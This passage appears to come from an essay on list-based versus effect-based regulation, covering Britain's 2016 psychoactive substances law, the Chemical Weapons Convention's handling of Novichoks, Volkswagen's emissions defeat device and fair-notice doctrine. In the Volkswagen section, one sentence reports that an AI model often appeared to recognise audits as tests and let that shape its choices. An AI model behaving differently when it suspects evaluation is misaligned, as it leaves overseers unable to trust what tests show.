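Rock and colleagues think China's bans mattered more than Britain's. China listed 116 substances in October 2015, only seven months before the British Act took effect, so the dates alone don't show which had more effect, but two details in their data support their view. Detections of the stimulant mephedrone fell from 34 in 2015 to 7 in 2016. Mephedrone was exempt from the 2016 Act because Britain had already banned it in 2010, so the Chinese ban better explains the fall. Synthetic cannabinoids were covered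 by the Act from the start or moved to the 1971 list, yet detections peaked in 2018 and again in 2021, and collapsed only after China banned the whole class.

China's class-wide ban applied to the drug factories, while Britain's ban on effects applied to the customers, so their results don't show that a class-wide ban is better written. A fair test would need a country that makes the drugs to ban them by their effect.

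Rock and colleagues also suggest that the 2016 Act pushed stimulant users towards cocaine, which is more dangerous than some of the drugs it replaced. Their figures support this only weakly. Detections of cocaine in deaths grew by about 21% a year from 2011 to 2015 and about 25% a year from 2015 to 2019, so most of the later growth looks like a continuation of the earlier trend. The Home Office found evidence, from interviews and similar sources, that some homeless and other vulnerable users had switched to traditional drugs, but it could not say how many.

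A law can cover a drug without stopping its use. The Act applied to every nitazene from the day the drug reached Britain, but deaths involving nitazenes in England and Wales still rose from 52 in 2023 to 195 in 2024, according to The Independent's *New record high drug deaths as killer nitazene opioid ravages UK streets* (2025). Changing the Act's wording would not have helped, because selling the drugs was already a crime.

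### Proving the effect in court

A function-based ban needs a definition that a court can apply. For a listed drug, a laboratory only has to identify the molecule. Under the 2016 Act, the prosecution must also prove that the substance can have a psychoactive effect, and it cannot ethically test an unknown drug on volunteers. Forensic scientists instead match the seized drug to a reference sample and rely on laboratory tests of how that substance acts on receptors.

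Defendants challenged this evidence in several cases about synthetic cannabinoids, and lost. Other cases concerned nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. In *R v Chapman* (2017), the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that canisters sold for recreation were exempt as medicines. In *R v Rochester* (2018), it held that the gas can have a psychoactive effect.

The problem is harder for a substance that nobody has tested. Rock and colleagues treat phenylpiracetam, a stimulant, as outside the Act because nobody had formally tested its psychoactivity, although it acts on receptors in the nervous system. They say the same of the synthetic cannabinoid with no tail. Strictly, the Act covers a substance because of what it can do, whether or not anyone has tested it. But the ban offers little protection if nobody can prove a breach, so new molecules are still immune in practice for a time, as they were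 under the list.

That period ends after one successful test. The government's laboratory can supply the same results and an expert's statement in every later case, and a binding judgment such as *Rochester* settles the matter for good. In practice, courts applying the function-based ban build up a list of substances they accept as psychoactive.

The two laws can also conflict. In December 2016, the ACMD recommended temporary bans on several drugs under the 1971 Act. The minister refused because the bans would have made it legal to possess the drugs in prison, where they were causing some of the worst problems. Drugs controlled under the 1971 Act are exempt from the 2016 Act, which bans possession in prison, and temporary bans do not make possession a crime.

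### Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had both kinds of rule from the beginning. Its general purpose criterion treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine and research into protection against chemical weapons. Chlorine is legal at a waterworks, for example, but becomes a chemical weapon when a soldier puts it in a bomb.

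The Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and chlorine is on none of them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*, Schedule 1 contains chemicals with primarily military uses, while Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that also have considerable peaceful uses.

Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret. When attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the Convention's lists of chemicals included no Novichoks. The attack still violated the Convention, because the general purpose criterion bans any chemical that someone intends to use as a poison. Member states added Novichoks and another group of nerve agents, the carbamates, to Schedule 1 on 27 November 2019. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi Research.

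Listing a chemical makes the existing ban easier to check. Governments must declare their Schedule 1 chemicals and the facilities that make them, and allow inspections. They also face strict limits on transferring these chemicals to other countries because, according to WTO guidance, the chemicals pose a high risk and lack legitimate uses. Failing to declare a Schedule 1 chemical is itself a violation, so an inspector who finds an undeclared one doesn't have to work out what its owner meant to do with it, as they would with an unlisted poison.

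A list also has to be kept up to date, and its drafters had not planned for this in detail. OPCW (2020), the organisation that administers the Convention, noted that the text does not explicitly state what governments must declare after a list changes. UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, asked whether the amendment had solved the underlying compliance problem or only hidden it temporarily.

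Two months after the amendment took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with what appears to have been a Novichok from a branch of the family that the new entries left out. Unanticipated substances often leave similar gaps in drug lists. The general purpose criterion still covered the Novichok, so its omission affected declarations and inspections but not the legality of the attack.

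The criterion also has a weak point, the definition of a permitted purpose. The Convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. In 2002, Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in a gas that apparently contained fentanyl-type drugs, and about 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Whether this was law enforcement or a chemical attack depended on how one read the exception. In 2021, member states decided that spraying drugs of this kind is not consistent with law enforcement.

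### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Limits on vehicle emissions are outcome-based. A carmaker may use any engine or filter, as long as the exhaust contains no more than a set amount of each pollutant. Regulators measured the exhaust in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds.

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests. When a car is tested on rollers, its wheels turn but nobody moves the steering wheel, and the software used such clues to decide when to switch on the full emission controls. It relaxed them on the road. The company did this because some of its engines could not meet the American limits without losing performance, according to Resources. AI models also often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts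 from Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a choice it made.

*The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* reports that the cars emitted more than 40 times the permitted amount of pollution on the road. The American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help form smog, was 0.07 grams per mile, so 40 times the limit is 2.8 grams per mile. Volkswagen kept this up for nearly seven years. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

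The regulator could have anticipated this from an earlier case. In the 1990s, manufacturers had programmed heavy truck engines to meet emissions limits at the speeds and loads used in the test, but to save fuel on long drives. Those trucks emitted more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers paid $83 million in a settlement, a record for the US Environmental Protection Agency at the time.

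This was an example of Goodhart's law. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* points out that American law already prohibited "defeat devices". Volkswagen therefore broke two rules, one about the result and one about the method, rather than exploiting a loophole in the usual sense. The measurement failed, and the rule about method did not help because nobody was inspecting the software.

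Regulators responded by making the test harder to recognise. In September 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers it would add tests under conditions drivers might normally meet. From September 2017, new car models in the European Union also had to pass a test on public roads with portable measuring equipment. The road limit was initially 2.1 times the laboratory limit, which for a diesel car meant 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80. In 2020 the road limit for new models fell to 1.43 times the laboratory limit, or about 114 milligrams. A car can no longer pass by keeping emissions low only in the laboratory, but the road test still has set ranges for temperature, altitude and driving style, and a manufacturer can design for those ranges and neglect everything outside them.

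An outcome-based rule also works only when regulators can wait for proof of harm. They can recall a car and fine its maker after several years of excess pollution, though that does not help people the pollution has already killed. With a nerve agent, waiting for proof would mean waiting for an attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore bans developing and storing chemical weapons as well as using them.

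### Fair notice and the cost of enforcement

Lawyers have a strong argument for lists despite their gaps. A criminal law should give fair notice, meaning that people can find out whether something is a crime before they do it. A vague law also gives police and prosecutors too much freedom to decide whom to punish.

In the United States, the Analogue Act of 1986 lets prosecutors treat an unlisted drug sold for human consumption as if it were on the list of controlled substances, if its structure is "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug and its effect is similar too. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), chemists disagreed about whether one drug's structure was similar enough, and a federal court in Colorado held that the law was too vague to apply to that drug. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove as well that the seller knew the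 drug was illegal or knew the features that made it an analogue. The Court reasoned that this reduced the risk that sellers would lack fair warning of what the law prohibits.

But a list does not always give sellers better notice of what is banned. Few shopkeepers could tell from a chemical formula whether a packet contained a banned cannabinoid, but anyone who sells a powder to get people high knows that it affects the mind. The Home Office quotes a police officer who had 24 head shops to visit in the week before the 2016 Act took effect. Fourteen had closed before the police could deliver a warning letter. A function-based rule is clear enough in typical cases but vague in borderline ones, as Oakland's rule on behavioural characteristics is when police search for a red coat.

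Lists are also cheaper to enforce once they exist. Suppose that adding a drug to a list costs £100,000 in research and official time, and each prosecution then needs a £100 laboratory test. A function-based ban costs nothing in advance, but each prosecution needs £5,000 of expert evidence about the drug's effect. The list becomes cheaper overall with the 21st prosecution for the same drug.

That calculation favours lists for cocaine, which has been on the market for over a century, and function-based bans for drugs that disappear quickly. Detections of ADB-BUTINACA in British deaths rose from 0 to 33 and fell to 1 within two years. Reusing expert evidence, which the 2016 Act allows, keeps the function-based ban competitive for longer. The government can also start with the function-based ban and list a drug only if it lasts. It moved the synthetic cannabinoids that were most common when the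 2016 Act began to the 1971 Act seven months later, and did the same with nitrous oxide in 2023.
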